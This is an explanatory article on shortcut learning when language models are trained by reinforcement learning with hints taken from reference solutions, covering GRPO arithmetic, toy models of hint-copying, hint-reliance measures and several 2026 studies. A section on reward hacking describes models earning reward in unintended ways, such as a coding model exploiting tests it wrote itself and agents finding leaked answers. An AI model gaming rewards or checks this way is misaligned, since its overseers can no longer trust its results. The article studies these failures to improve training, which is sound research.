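# Shortcut learning in reinforcement learning with privileged hints

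## What it means to train with a hint

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt problems and then making the attempts that earned a reward more probable. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. Many training methods therefore show the model part of a correct solution, called a hint, during training and remove it at test time. Hints produce more rewarded attempts, but the model may learn to solve problems only when it has the hint. This is a case of shortcut learning, in which a system does well in training by using a rule that fails when conditions change.

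One problem in DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of mathematics problems for training language models, is to find the smallest natural number n for which n² − n + 11 has exactly four prime factors, counting repeats. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example from its set of hard problems. The set includes only problems that the paper's model, the small open-weight Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed in all 128 attempts, each limited to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

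The reference solution (the correct worked solution available in training) is short. Checking remainders shows that 2, 3, 5 and 7 never divide n² − n + 11, so each of the four primes is at least 11. The smallest candidate is 11⁴ = 14,641, but no whole number n gives that value. The next smallest is 11³ × 13 = 17,303, which gives n = 132. Almost all the difficulty is in noticing that the small primes are ruled out, which leaves only two quadratic equations to solve. The obvious route otherwise is to factor the values one by one up to n = 132.

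A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row may still be able to solve it. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time. Qu and colleagues put the untrained model's success rate across the whole hard set at 0.57% per attempt. So "never solves" means "solves so rarely that successes almost never occur during training", which is nearly as bad, as the arithmetic of the training method shows.

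### From a group of attempts to an update

The *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes the text y given the problem x. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the problem, sampled from the policy. The *reward* is the score an automatic checker assigns to the rollout, here 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The reasoning before the answer does not affect the score.

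Most of the work on hints uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The standard method before it, PPO, trained a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G rollouts on the same problem and compares each one with the rest of the group. The advantage of rollout i is

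$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the rollout carries that same advantage. The update then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The full objective also caps how much a single step can gain from changing the policy, and it penalises drift away from a reference model.

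In a group of eight with one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful rollout therefore has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so the update strongly reinforces a rare success. If all eight fail, which makes an *all-fail group*, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is also 0, which is why implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) The penalty for drift, if a training run includes one, may still move the weights a little, but not because of anything related to solving the problem. Qu and colleagues leave the penalty out, so their update on such a group is exactly zero. A group in which all eight succeed is just as uninformative, because every advantage is again 0.

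Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* that the stall comes from finite sampling, so it doesn't mean the problem offers nothing to learn. The true success probability may well respond to changes in the weights, but an estimate built from eight failures is zero.

How often does a group contain both successes and failures? If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all G succeed with probability p^G. What remains is the probability of a mixed group:

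$$s(p;G) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For G = 8 this gives:

| Success probability p | Probability that the group is mixed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |

At p = 0.01, training has to visit the problem about 13 times, on average, to get one informative group. At p = 0.001, it takes about 125 visits. Larger groups help, but even 64 rollouts at p = 0.01 raise the probability of an informative group only to 0.47, for eight times the computation. A hint that lifts p from 0.01 to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.99 with the original eight rollouts. The bottom rows of the table show that a hint that makes the problem trivial removes the signal again, because every rollout in a group then succeeds.

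In practice, many problems provide no reward signal. Qu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct produced no correct rollout on more than half of the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, even with 32 attempts per problem and up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. Liao and colleagues trained the same model, without hints, on 4,500 problems for which earlier training had never produced a correct rollout. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell as training went on, which they attributed to overfitting on the few problems that did yield a reward.

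Qu and colleagues tried several other ways to address the shortage. Plain reinforcement learning on 256 hard problems eventually raised the success rate per attempt on those problems from 0.57% to 13.55%, since later updates can build on a lucky success. Adding 256 easy problems to the training set lowered the final rate to 8.22%. A bonus for more random token choices made the output increasingly random without helping the model solve more problems. Training the model to imitate the full reference solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, left the rate at 2.00%, and the model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition dropped from 48% to 34%. This last result is a good reason to put the solution in the model's input rather than the training target. But it comes from one model and one collection of solutions, and imitation may work better when the solutions resemble the model's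 own reasoning.

When a hint h moves the solution into the input, the rollouts come from π(y | x, h), and the update changes their probability given both x and h. This directly improves *hinted success*, the probability of solving the problem with the hint in the input. At test time, what matters is *unhinted success*, the probability of solving it from x alone. The formula for s(p;G) does not show this difference. Both probabilities depend on the same weights, so raising one may well raise the other, but nothing in the advantage formula guarantees it.

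### Privileged information, shortcuts and reward hacking

The reference solution is an example of *privileged information*, which is anything the learner or its teacher may see in training but the learner will not have at test time. *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) introduced the term, and *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the formal version. Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs (x, y) to find a rule that predicts y from x. Learning with privileged information uses triplets (x, x*, y), but the rule must still predict y from x alone. In one example from the 2015 paper, x is what doctors know before surgery, y is the outcome three weeks later, and x* is the record of complications during and after the operation, which hospitals have for past patients but not for a patient who hasn't had the surgery yet.

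Their algorithm fits two functions at once. One takes x* and estimates how large an error to tolerate on each training example. The other is the prediction rule, which takes only x, so removing x* at test time doesn't change its input. In hinted reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy itself receives the privileged information during training and must later work without it, so the policy can come to depend on that information.

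This kind of dependence is a *shortcut*, a rule that earns reward under training conditions but fails when those conditions change. The concept is older than hinted training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many cases, including an image classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them. Another model detected pneumonia well in X-rays from hospitals in its training data but badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there.

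The simplest demonstration in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners, and a small network learned the positions instead of the shapes. Only pictures with the positions changed could reveal this, because both rules give the right answer on new pictures with the same layout. Similarly, a model that scores well on new problems with hints may have learned a real skill or may depend completely on the hints, and only a test without hints can show which.

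Designers include the hint on purpose, whereas the grass was in the photographs by accident. Qu and colleagues, for example, prompt the model to study the partial solution and complete it. Using the hint is the right behaviour during training, and it counts as a shortcut only because the hint will be missing later.

*Reward hacking* is different, though the two overlap. It means earning the measured reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and so makes messes to clean. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They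 prove that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant.

A coding task in *Right in the Right Way* (2026) shows how a proxy reward can differ from the true reward. The model writes both a program and its tests, and the training reward depends on whether the program passes those tests. A model trained on this reward alone quickly learned to exploit it. By contrast, a model can learn a shortcut without hacking the reward. In the prime-factor problem, a model that reads the opening of the solution and then answers 132 is correct, and the reward is valid. If the model fails without that opening, it has learned a shortcut.

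### Where the reference solution sits

Three arrangements let privileged information into training, and results from one don't automatically apply to the others.

In hinted training, the learner itself sees the hint. Qu and colleagues give the model a *prefix*, the first part of a solution, to continue. Liao and colleagues have the model write a plan from the reference solution and then attempt the problem with the plan in its input. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to write hints in response to the learner's mistakes. It favours hints with low *hint reliance*, a measure of how much more probable a successful rollout is with the hint than without it. All three methods remove the hint at test time.

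In the teacher-only arrangement, the learner attempts the problem from x alone, while a teacher that has the reference solution supplies the training signal. The teacher is often the same model with extra text in its input, and the technique is then called *self-distillation*. The risk is that the learner copies behaviour that makes sense only for someone who has read the solution.

The remaining arrangement is usually an accident. Someone leaves an answer in the prompt, or in a file the model can open, and the model gets the reward by finding it. This is reward hacking in the strict sense. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates hacks that exploit a flawed reward from hacks that exploit a loosely constrained environment, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. A leaked answer belongs mostly in the second category, because the checker may be sound and the fix is to remove the answer.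 Researchers also create such openings deliberately. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds exploits into text games so that a monitoring program can determine with certainty whether a model used one.

### Two meanings of "cheating"

When people say that a model "cheats" with a hint, they may mean either of two failures. The model may lack a skill, so it succeeds with the hint and fails without it. Or it may rationalise, writing reasoning to fit an answer it already has.

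Suppose the hint for the prime-factor problem were the number 132. The model could compute 132² − 132 + 11 = 17,303, factor that as 11³ × 13, and answer 132. These steps would be correct, but they wouldn't show that 132 is the *smallest* such n, which is what the problem asks for. The rollout would still earn full reward because the checker compares final answers. Xia and colleagues prevent the simplest version of this shortcut by rejecting any hint that gives away the final answer or a key intermediate computation.

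The two failures can occur separately and need different tests. A model may reason soundly from the remark about small primes to the answer but never come up with that remark unaided, in which case it lacks the skill but isn't rationalising. Another may work backwards from the answer whenever it has one, yet solve the problem properly when it doesn't. Measuring the success rate without the hint reveals a missing skill. Detecting rationalisation requires reading the reasoning, or supplying a wrong answer and checking whether the argument changes to fit it.

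## Why reward can teach a policy to use the hint instead of solving

Unhinted success is the average reward of rollouts written without a hint:

$$J_0(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and R(x, y) for the reward of rollout y on problem x. Training with a hint h maximises hinted success instead:

$$J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,h}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,h)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

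The reward is the same in both, and only the policy's input differs. A training step moves the weights along the gradient, which is the direction in which the objective rises fastest. For the hinted objective the gradient is

$$\nabla J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Every log-probability in this formula is conditional on h. The update makes a token more probable *given that the hint is in the input*, and no term measures what the policy does when the hint is missing. GRPO uses the advantage in place of R, but the log-probabilities keep the same condition. In the loss that Liao and colleagues write out, even the penalty for drifting away from the reference model compares the two models on the hinted input. (Their method gives hints only on problems where every unhinted rollout failed, so the rest of the training data still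 follows the unhinted objective.)

Because the weights are shared, a small step of size η along the hinted gradient also changes unhinted success, by roughly

$$\Delta J_0 \approx \eta\,\nabla J_0 \cdot \nabla J_h$$

If this dot product is positive, training with hints improves the policy's performance without them. If it is zero, that performance doesn't change, and if it is negative, that performance gets worse. The training reward doesn't indicate which case applies.

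### Copying or solving

A toy example shows how the dot product can turn negative. Suppose the hint contains the answer. With the hint in its input, the policy copies the answer with probability c and always succeeds. Otherwise it works through the problem and succeeds 20% of the time. Hinted success is then

$$J_h = c + 0.2(1-c) = 0.2 + 0.8c$$

Let z be the logit of copying, so that c = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient on z is

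$$\frac{dJ_h}{dz} = 0.8\,c(1-c)$$

This is positive for any c strictly between 0 and 1, so copying keeps growing.

The same thing happens inside a single GRPO group. For example, in a group of eight rollouts at c = 0.5, four might copy the hint and succeed while the other four try to solve the problem and only one succeeds. With five successes, each success has an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29. The copying rollouts average +0.77 and the solving rollouts average −0.77, so the update makes the policy less likely to try solving the problem, even though one of the four attempts worked.

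Without the hint, the policy has no answer to copy, so a rollout that jumps straight to an answer fails. Success without hints therefore depends on whether the policy learned to jump to an answer only when a hint is present.

Suppose the policy skips the work with the same probability c whether or not it has a hint. As c rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the success rate without a hint, 0.2(1 − c), falls from 0.1 to 0.002. The success rate with a hint rises from 0.6 to 0.992, so the training curve looks excellent. We call this outcome *harm*.

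Suppose instead that the policy copies only when it sees a hint. Without one, it still works through the problem and succeeds 20% of the time. But as the probability c of copying a hint rises, the policy gets less practice at solving. Let s be the success rate of an attempt that doesn't copy, and give s its own logit. With a hint, the gradient on that logit is (1 − c)s(1 − s), which falls fiftyfold from 0.08 at c = 0.5 to 0.0016 at c = 0.99. GRPO adds a further problem at c = 0.99, because about 94% of groups of eight would consist entirely of successes and give no signal. Call this outcome *stagnation*, where hinted success rises while unhinted success stays about the same.

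If honest attempts succeed with probability s instead of 20%, the gradient on copying becomes (1 − s)c(1 − c). For a given c, this gradient is largest on problems where honest attempts rarely succeed, which are the problems that get hints.

An obvious precaution is to mix in rollouts without hints. Let a fraction w of rollouts have the hint, and assume the worst case, in which the copying habit carries over. The gradient on copying is then

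$$\big[w(1-s) - (1-w)s\big]\,c(1-c) = (w - s)\,c(1-c)$$

So copying shrinks only if w, the share of rollouts with hints, is smaller than s, the success rate of honest attempts. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, copying shrinks only when fewer than a fifth of the rollouts have hints. If they almost never succeed, almost no rollouts can have hints. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would change the exact threshold. A real policy can also see whether a hint is present, so it can learn different behavior with and without hints, which makes stagnation more likely than harm.

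The example is deliberately pessimistic. Many methods never reveal the answer, and continuing a partial solution can require real skill. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), for instance, training only on problems with a solution prefix improved performance when no prefix was given.

### Copying in trained models

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation close to the toy example. Each synthetic problem requires a short sequence of decisions and then an answer. Each hard problem contains four "hard" decisions, on which the untrained policy has no preference for the correct option. One training version always showed the full rationale, including the final answer. The policy learned to use that answer, and without the rationale its accuracy was 1%, the level of chance. For the hard problems this counts as stagnation, because the policy had no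 earlier ability to solve them that it could lose. Ordinary GRPO without hints scored 0.0% on them after three epochs, compared with 99.1% on easy ones.

Phan and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained a real model with complete hints. Training reward rose sharply, but reward on validation problems without hints stayed low. Early in training, the model earned high reward with answers only a few tokens long, which is hard to explain except as copying from the hint.

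In the paper's own method, the model first attempts the problem without a hint. If it fails, it tries again with part of the reference solution, and any improved response becomes a training target for the original prompt. The extra loss is −log π(y | x) instead of the hinted objective's −log π(y | x, h), so the update raises the probability of the response given the prompt alone.

This change makes it possible to prove something about unhinted success. Let p₀ and p₁ be the unhinted success probabilities before and after an update, and let ΔL be the drop in the average loss on a fixed set of successful responses. Let D₀ measure how much those responses differ from the successes the policy would have produced without a hint (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence). Phan and colleagues show that

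$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_0} \ge \Delta L - D_0$$

If the loss falls by more than D₀, unhinted success must rise. This guarantee is weakest when the hint led to a solution very unlike any the policy would find by itself, because D₀ is then large. This didn't prevent learning in the simulation, where an average of only 7.4 accepted responses per run raised accuracy on hard test problems to 99.5%, partly because the same few hard decisions recur across problems.

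A hint that stops halfway through the solution leaves less to copy. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) tested QuestA, an existing method that adds the first half of the reference solution to the problem. They trained two small models with QuestA, then tested them on the training problems with and without the hint. They measured pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Without the hint, pass@8 was 27.34 points lower for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 10.83 points lower for Qwen3-4B-Base.

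Training can't account for all of those gaps, because half a solution makes a problem easier for any model, even before training. Comparing training methods better shows the effect of training. When Le and colleagues used four hinted and four unhinted rollouts per problem instead of eight hinted ones, the gaps shrank to 21.33 and 8.13 points.

On new problems without hints, the QuestA models improved on their starting point, but often by less than models trained without hints. Across four competition benchmarks, the 1.7B model averaged 31.58% before training, 34.84% after QuestA and 35.66% after plain GRPO. The order was the same for the 4B model. For two Llama models, QuestA averaged slightly higher than GRPO but scored lower on two of the six benchmarks. This harm is much milder than in the toy example, because hints mostly made these models improve less than they could have.

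In the same experiments, Le and colleagues also trained a single *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that they add to the model's internal activations at one layer. They trained it to make the responses the model writes with a hint more probable when the input contains only the problem. The vector is the same for every problem, so it cannot contain the solution to any particular one. It recovered 11.11 of the 21.33 lost points and 4.51 of the 8.13, so about half of the lost success didn't depend on information in the hint. One reading is that the model had learned a better way of working and used it mainly when a hint was present, like the policy in the stagnation case that behaves differently with and without one. But training the vector may also have added some ability that the model didn't have before.

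### Hinted reward shift

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Learn*, looked for the problem in the updates themselves. They began with a common recipe in which the model attempts every problem without a hint and, if all eight rollouts fail, tries again with one. The loss adds the two kinds of rollout:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinted-solve}}$$

Throughout Qwen3-8B's training, the average absolute advantage of hinted rollouts was at least as large as that of unhinted rollouts. The recipe makes this likely because a problem gets a hint only if every rollout in its unhinted group fails. All the training signal on that problem then comes from hinted rollouts.

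Wang and colleagues also measured the angle between the gradients of the two losses over the first 50 steps, and often found it close to 90 degrees. At a right angle, the dot product above is zero, so improving hinted success has, to a first approximation, no effect on unhinted success, which matches the stagnation. They call this pattern *hinted reward shift*, the tendency of training updates to improve solving with hints more than solving without them.

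The angles between the two gradients are weaker evidence than they look, because the gradients come from different problems as well as different inputs. The unhinted loss gets its signal from problems the model sometimes solves, and the hinted loss from problems it has just failed. Two sets of unhinted problems might also give nearly perpendicular gradients in a model with billions of weights, so a fair test would need to include that baseline.

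Even a perpendicular gradient can slow learning, though. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, keeps the size of each step roughly constant, so the more of a step goes towards hinted solving, the less is left for unhinted solving. Hinted rollouts can also far outnumber unhinted ones. With four hints per failed problem and eight rollouts per hint, each failed problem yields 32 hinted rollouts. If the policy fails half of a batch of 128 problems, there are 2,048 hinted rollouts, compared with 512 unhinted ones on the other 64 problems.

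When training used several hints per failed problem, accuracy without hints rose faster at first but later declined. With one hint, it rose more slowly but kept improving. Early in training, most hard problems give no signal without a hint, so extra hinted rollouts have almost no downside. Later, more problems give a signal without a hint, and the hinted rollouts compete with it.

HATCH, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, reduces the weight of hinted rollouts as this change happens. Let ρ_none be the fraction of problems in a batch with no successful unhinted rollout, and ρ_partial the fraction with some successes and some failures, both smoothed over recent steps. The method computes

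$$p_t = \frac{\rho_{\text{none}}}{\rho_{\text{none}} + \rho_{\text{partial}}}, \qquad \beta_t = \mathrm{clip}(\kappa\,p_t^{\gamma},\,0,\,1)$$

and multiplies every hinted advantage by β_t. The constant κ sets the overall strength and γ sets how sharply the weight falls. The best value of γ among the three they tried was 5, which is steep. With κ = 1, a batch in which all-fail groups outnumber mixed groups by nine to one gives hinted rollouts a weight of 0.59. At three to one the weight is 0.24, and at equal numbers it is 0.03.

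HATCH also has the model write its own hints from the reference solution and rewards it for hints that help it succeed. When the gradient for writing hints points against the gradient for solving problems, HATCH removes the opposing component.

The researchers trained three models on 9,800 mathematics problems and tested them without hints on nine benchmarks. The table shows average percentage accuracy over three runs. HiLL is Xia and colleagues' hint-writing method.

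| Model | Before training | GRPO | QuestA | HiLL | HATCH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4.49 | 5.39 | 6.07 | 5.74 | 7.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.24 | 36.43 | 37.01 | 37.15 | 39.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.02 | 47.58 | 49.07 | 49.44 | 53.76 |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, QuestA beat GRPO at every model size, but Le and colleagues found it behind GRPO on both Qwen models. Le and colleagues always showed half the solution, while Wang and colleagues used a two-stage curriculum that gradually shows less of it. This difference may explain the conflicting results, although the training data and model versions also differed.

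HATCH's lead over GRPO doesn't by itself prove that the weighting rule matters, because HATCH also generates many more rollouts. A fixed-weight variant is a better test because it kept the extra rollouts and the other parts of the method but didn't reduce the weight of hinted rollouts over time. Its accuracy on Qwen3-8B was 44.96%, nearly three points below the 47.58% that GRPO reached without hints, whereas HATCH, with its adaptive weight, finished about six points above GRPO. Two preset schedules for lowering the weight landed between the fixed-weight variant and HATCH. Here too, the fixed-weight model improved on its starting accuracy of 38.02%, but by less than it did with GRPO.

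The weighting rule also reversed the earlier result on the number of hints. By step 220, HATCH reached about 51% with two or four hints per failed problem, against about 44% with one. More hinted practice helped as long as it faded out in time.

### What makes a cue attractive

Hinted reward shift describes where the training signal goes, but whether the model comes to rely on the hint also depends on what else it could have learned from the same rewarded rollouts. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied which features image and toy classifiers come to rely on. They distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the correct label, from its *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

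One experiment used data with two features and varied how reliably each predicted the label and how large its signal was in the input. In one setting, the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut feature only 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large. An optimal classifier would rely more on the core feature. Nonlinear networks relied too heavily on the shortcut, especially deeper ones, while linear networks were nearly unbiased. Similarly, when pictures contained a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less reliable.

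A cue can become easier to use as it becomes more predictive. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability increased with its correlation with the correct label.

These experiments all used supervised classifiers, so they apply to hinted reinforcement learning only by analogy. Hermann and colleagues had to make a shortcut very easy to extract before classifiers relied on it over a more reliable feature. By that analogy, a policy should be even more likely to rely on an answer revealed in the prompt than the classifiers were to rely on any of these shortcuts, because the answer predicts reward almost perfectly and takes no reasoning to use.

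In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which a Python interpreter is useful. In each run, they attached one irrelevant piece of text to the factual questions, such as a made-up label that looked like an entry in a web index. After training, they added the same text to mathematics problems and counted how often the model searched the web.

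The label raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1% on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, and from 2.7% to 22.6% on DeepMath, the source of the math training problems. The label had little effect on models trained without it. The reward checked only the final answer, so a pointless search didn't lower the reward if the answer was still correct.

The reverse experiment produced no clear shortcut. Yang and colleagues added Python-like text to the mathematics problems, and the model's use of Python on factual questions hardly changed. The results seem to differ because the model learned to answer factual questions but made little progress on mathematics. Over 30 training steps, its validation accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model associates a cue with a behaviour only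 once it can use that behaviour successfully. The meaning of the cue also matters. When they added the Python-like text to factual questions, which the model learned to answer, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 percentage points.

If that account is right, copying from a hint is a shortcut that can earn reward from the first step of reinforcement learning, because a language model can already repeat text from its prompt.

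Yang and colleagues then weakened the correlation for one cue, an instruction about how to format the answer. The left column shows what share of the training examples with this cue were factual questions. The other columns give the increase in web searches that the cue caused, in percentage points.

| Correlation | DeepMath | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
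| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut largely vanishes somewhere between 80% and 70%. This doesn't justify a rule such as "keep hints below 80% of the training data", because the table covers only one cue, with one run of 30 steps at each level. The cue was also irrelevant to the task, whereas a hint helps solve it.

A denser reward removed the shortcut without any change to the data. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5 points. With this penalty, the three cues that had caused needless searching changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on mathematics didn't fall. The penalty works because it applies to the decision to search, which the final-answer reward doesn't measure. A similar penalty for hints would be harder to design because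 using an available hint is often sensible, whereas a web search on an arithmetic problem is plainly unnecessary.

Reinforcement learning agents learned shortcuts of this kind before language models were trained with hints. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that coins spread over the last fifth of each training level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

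Exceptions helped greatly in the coin game at a rate of 2%, but the tool-use shortcut persisted even at 20%. A likely reason is that exceptions correct a shortcut only if it loses reward on them. An agent that runs past a moved coin gets no reward for that level, whereas a model that makes an unnecessary search usually still gets full reward.

Problems without hints can serve the same purpose as moving the coin, since copying fails on them. But if the model never solves those problems, every attempt in a group fails and the group provides no correction. The coin game also differs in that going to the coin works wherever the coin is, so the agent has a reason to drop the shortcut altogether. With hints, a policy can copy when it has a hint and solve when it doesn't, and lose no reward by copying. Mixing in unhinted problems can therefore prevent harm but still leave the policy with little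 reason to practise solving the problems that come with hints.

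## Measuring how much a success depends on the hint

The simplest way to test whether a model depends on a hint is to remove the hint and see how far accuracy falls. This works for a finished model and a large test set, but it doesn't help much in choosing between hints for one hard problem during training. If eight unhinted rollouts all fail, the estimate of unhinted success is zero for every hint, so the drop only ranks hints by how much easier they make the problem. Xia and colleagues needed a finer measure for HiLL, their hint-writing method, so they compute one from the probabilities of rollouts instead of counts of successes.

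The measure starts with one rollout y that the model wrote with the hint h in its input. The model scores this text twice, once with the hint and once without it. Scoring means running the finished text through the model and adding up the log-probability of every token, so it requires no new attempts. The *hint reliance* of the rollout is the difference between the two scores:

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, h) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

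The logarithms are natural. A reliance of 0 means that the text was equally probable with and without the hint, and a reliance of 5 means that it was e⁵, or about 148, times as probable with the hint. The reliance for a problem and hint together is the average over the hinted rollouts that reached the correct answer:

$$\rho_c = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,h)}\big[\rho(y) \,\big|\, R(x,y)=1\big]$$

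Xia and colleagues illustrate the idea with two hints for a problem that requires simplifying an expression. One is "try factoring the left-hand side", a strategy the model could have found by itself. The other gives the factorisation, x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3), which completes the critical step for the model.

Some invented numbers show why the two hints differ in reliance. Suppose the real expression is harder than this one. Without a hint, the model thinks of factoring in 10% of attempts and gets the factors right in 5% of those. The general hint raises the first figure to 90% and doesn't change the second. The 5% cancels in the subtraction, so the reliance is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. The explicit hint raises the probability of the whole correct step from 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% to 90%, so its reliance is log(0.9/0.005) = 5.2. Reliance also depends on the model. If the model got the factors right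 in 95% of the attempts where it thought of factoring, instead of 5%, the explicit hint would also have a reliance of about 2.2.

### From reliance to unhinted success

Let p_h be the hinted success probability and p the unhinted one. Let Q_h(y) be the probability of rollout y among the correct hinted rollouts, and Q(y) its probability among the correct unhinted ones. For any correct rollout,

$$\pi(y \mid x,h) = p_h\,Q_h(y), \qquad \pi(y \mid x) = p\,Q(y)$$

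Substituting these into the definition of reliance gives

$$\rho(y) = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + \log\frac{Q_h(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The first term is the same for every rollout, so averaging over the correct hinted rollouts leaves it unchanged. The average of the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of correct rollouts:

$$\rho_c = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_h \,\|\, Q)$$

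A KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, over samples from the first distribution. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Here it measures how different the successful solutions look when the model has the hint. Because it can't be negative, ρ_c is at least log(p_h/p), and rearranging gives a lower bound on unhinted success:

$$p \ge p_h\,e^{-\rho_c}$$

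For example, suppose half of hinted rollouts succeed, 1% of unhinted rollouts succeed, and the reliance is 5. The log-ratio is log(0.5/0.01) = 3.91, so the divergence must be the remaining 1.09. The bound is 0.5 × e⁻⁵ = 0.0034, about a third of the true rate of 0.01.

To see why the bound is too low, suppose the model can solve the problem by algebra or by geometry. Every successful rollout uses geometry when the model has the hint, but only a third do when it doesn't. If the geometric solutions have the same distribution in both cases, the divergence is log 3 ≈ 1.10, almost the same as in the example. The bound effectively counts only the geometric third of the unhinted successes, because the hinted rollouts provide no information about the algebraic ones.

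### What the bound leaves open

The hinted and unhinted success rates, p_h and p, both describe the same model before any update, and p doesn't depend on the hint. Xia and colleagues nevertheless present the bound as a result about transfer from hinted to unhinted success. Suppose a second hint also gives p_h = 0.5 but has a reliance of 4. The bound rises from 0.0034 to 0.0092, which is a tighter estimate of p, but p is still 0.01.

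For training, the relevant quantity is p after an update. This depends on the dot product between the hinted and unhinted gradients, which doesn't appear in the bound. The dot product is plausibly positive when the model assigns the rollout nearly the same probability with and without the hint, but low reliance on the hint doesn't guarantee it.

The inequality that Phan and colleagues proved compares two points in time. One could apply it to HiLL by scoring the correct hinted rollouts without the hint, before and after an update.

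The bound also tends to become useless for long solutions. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) measured reliance, without adjusting for length, on an 8-billion-parameter model that solves physics problems in up to 12,288 tokens. The hint described the problem's physical set-up. Correct hinted rollouts had a reliance between 400 and 580, which puts the bound below 10⁻¹⁷³. Even if the unhinted success rate were one in a million, the log-ratio would be at most 14, so nearly all of that reliance would be divergence.

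Yang concludes that the bound gives no reason to expect transfer. The bound doesn't rule transfer out, though, because a lower bound near zero is compatible with any success rate. Early in the training run, hinted rollouts did better than unhinted ones, but the final model, tested without hints on held-out problems, was not detectably better than one trained without hints.

Much of a large divergence may come from phrases that mention the hint rather than from the reasoning. Xia and colleagues found that introducing a hint with words such as "Here is a hint to help you" led the model to write phrases like "Given the hint", which are improbable without one. If such a phrase were 10,000 times as probable with the hint, it would add 9.2 to the reliance. In the earlier example, the bound would fall from 0.0034 to 0.00000034, even if the rest of the solution stayed the same. HiLL therefore places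 the hint directly after the problem, with no introduction.

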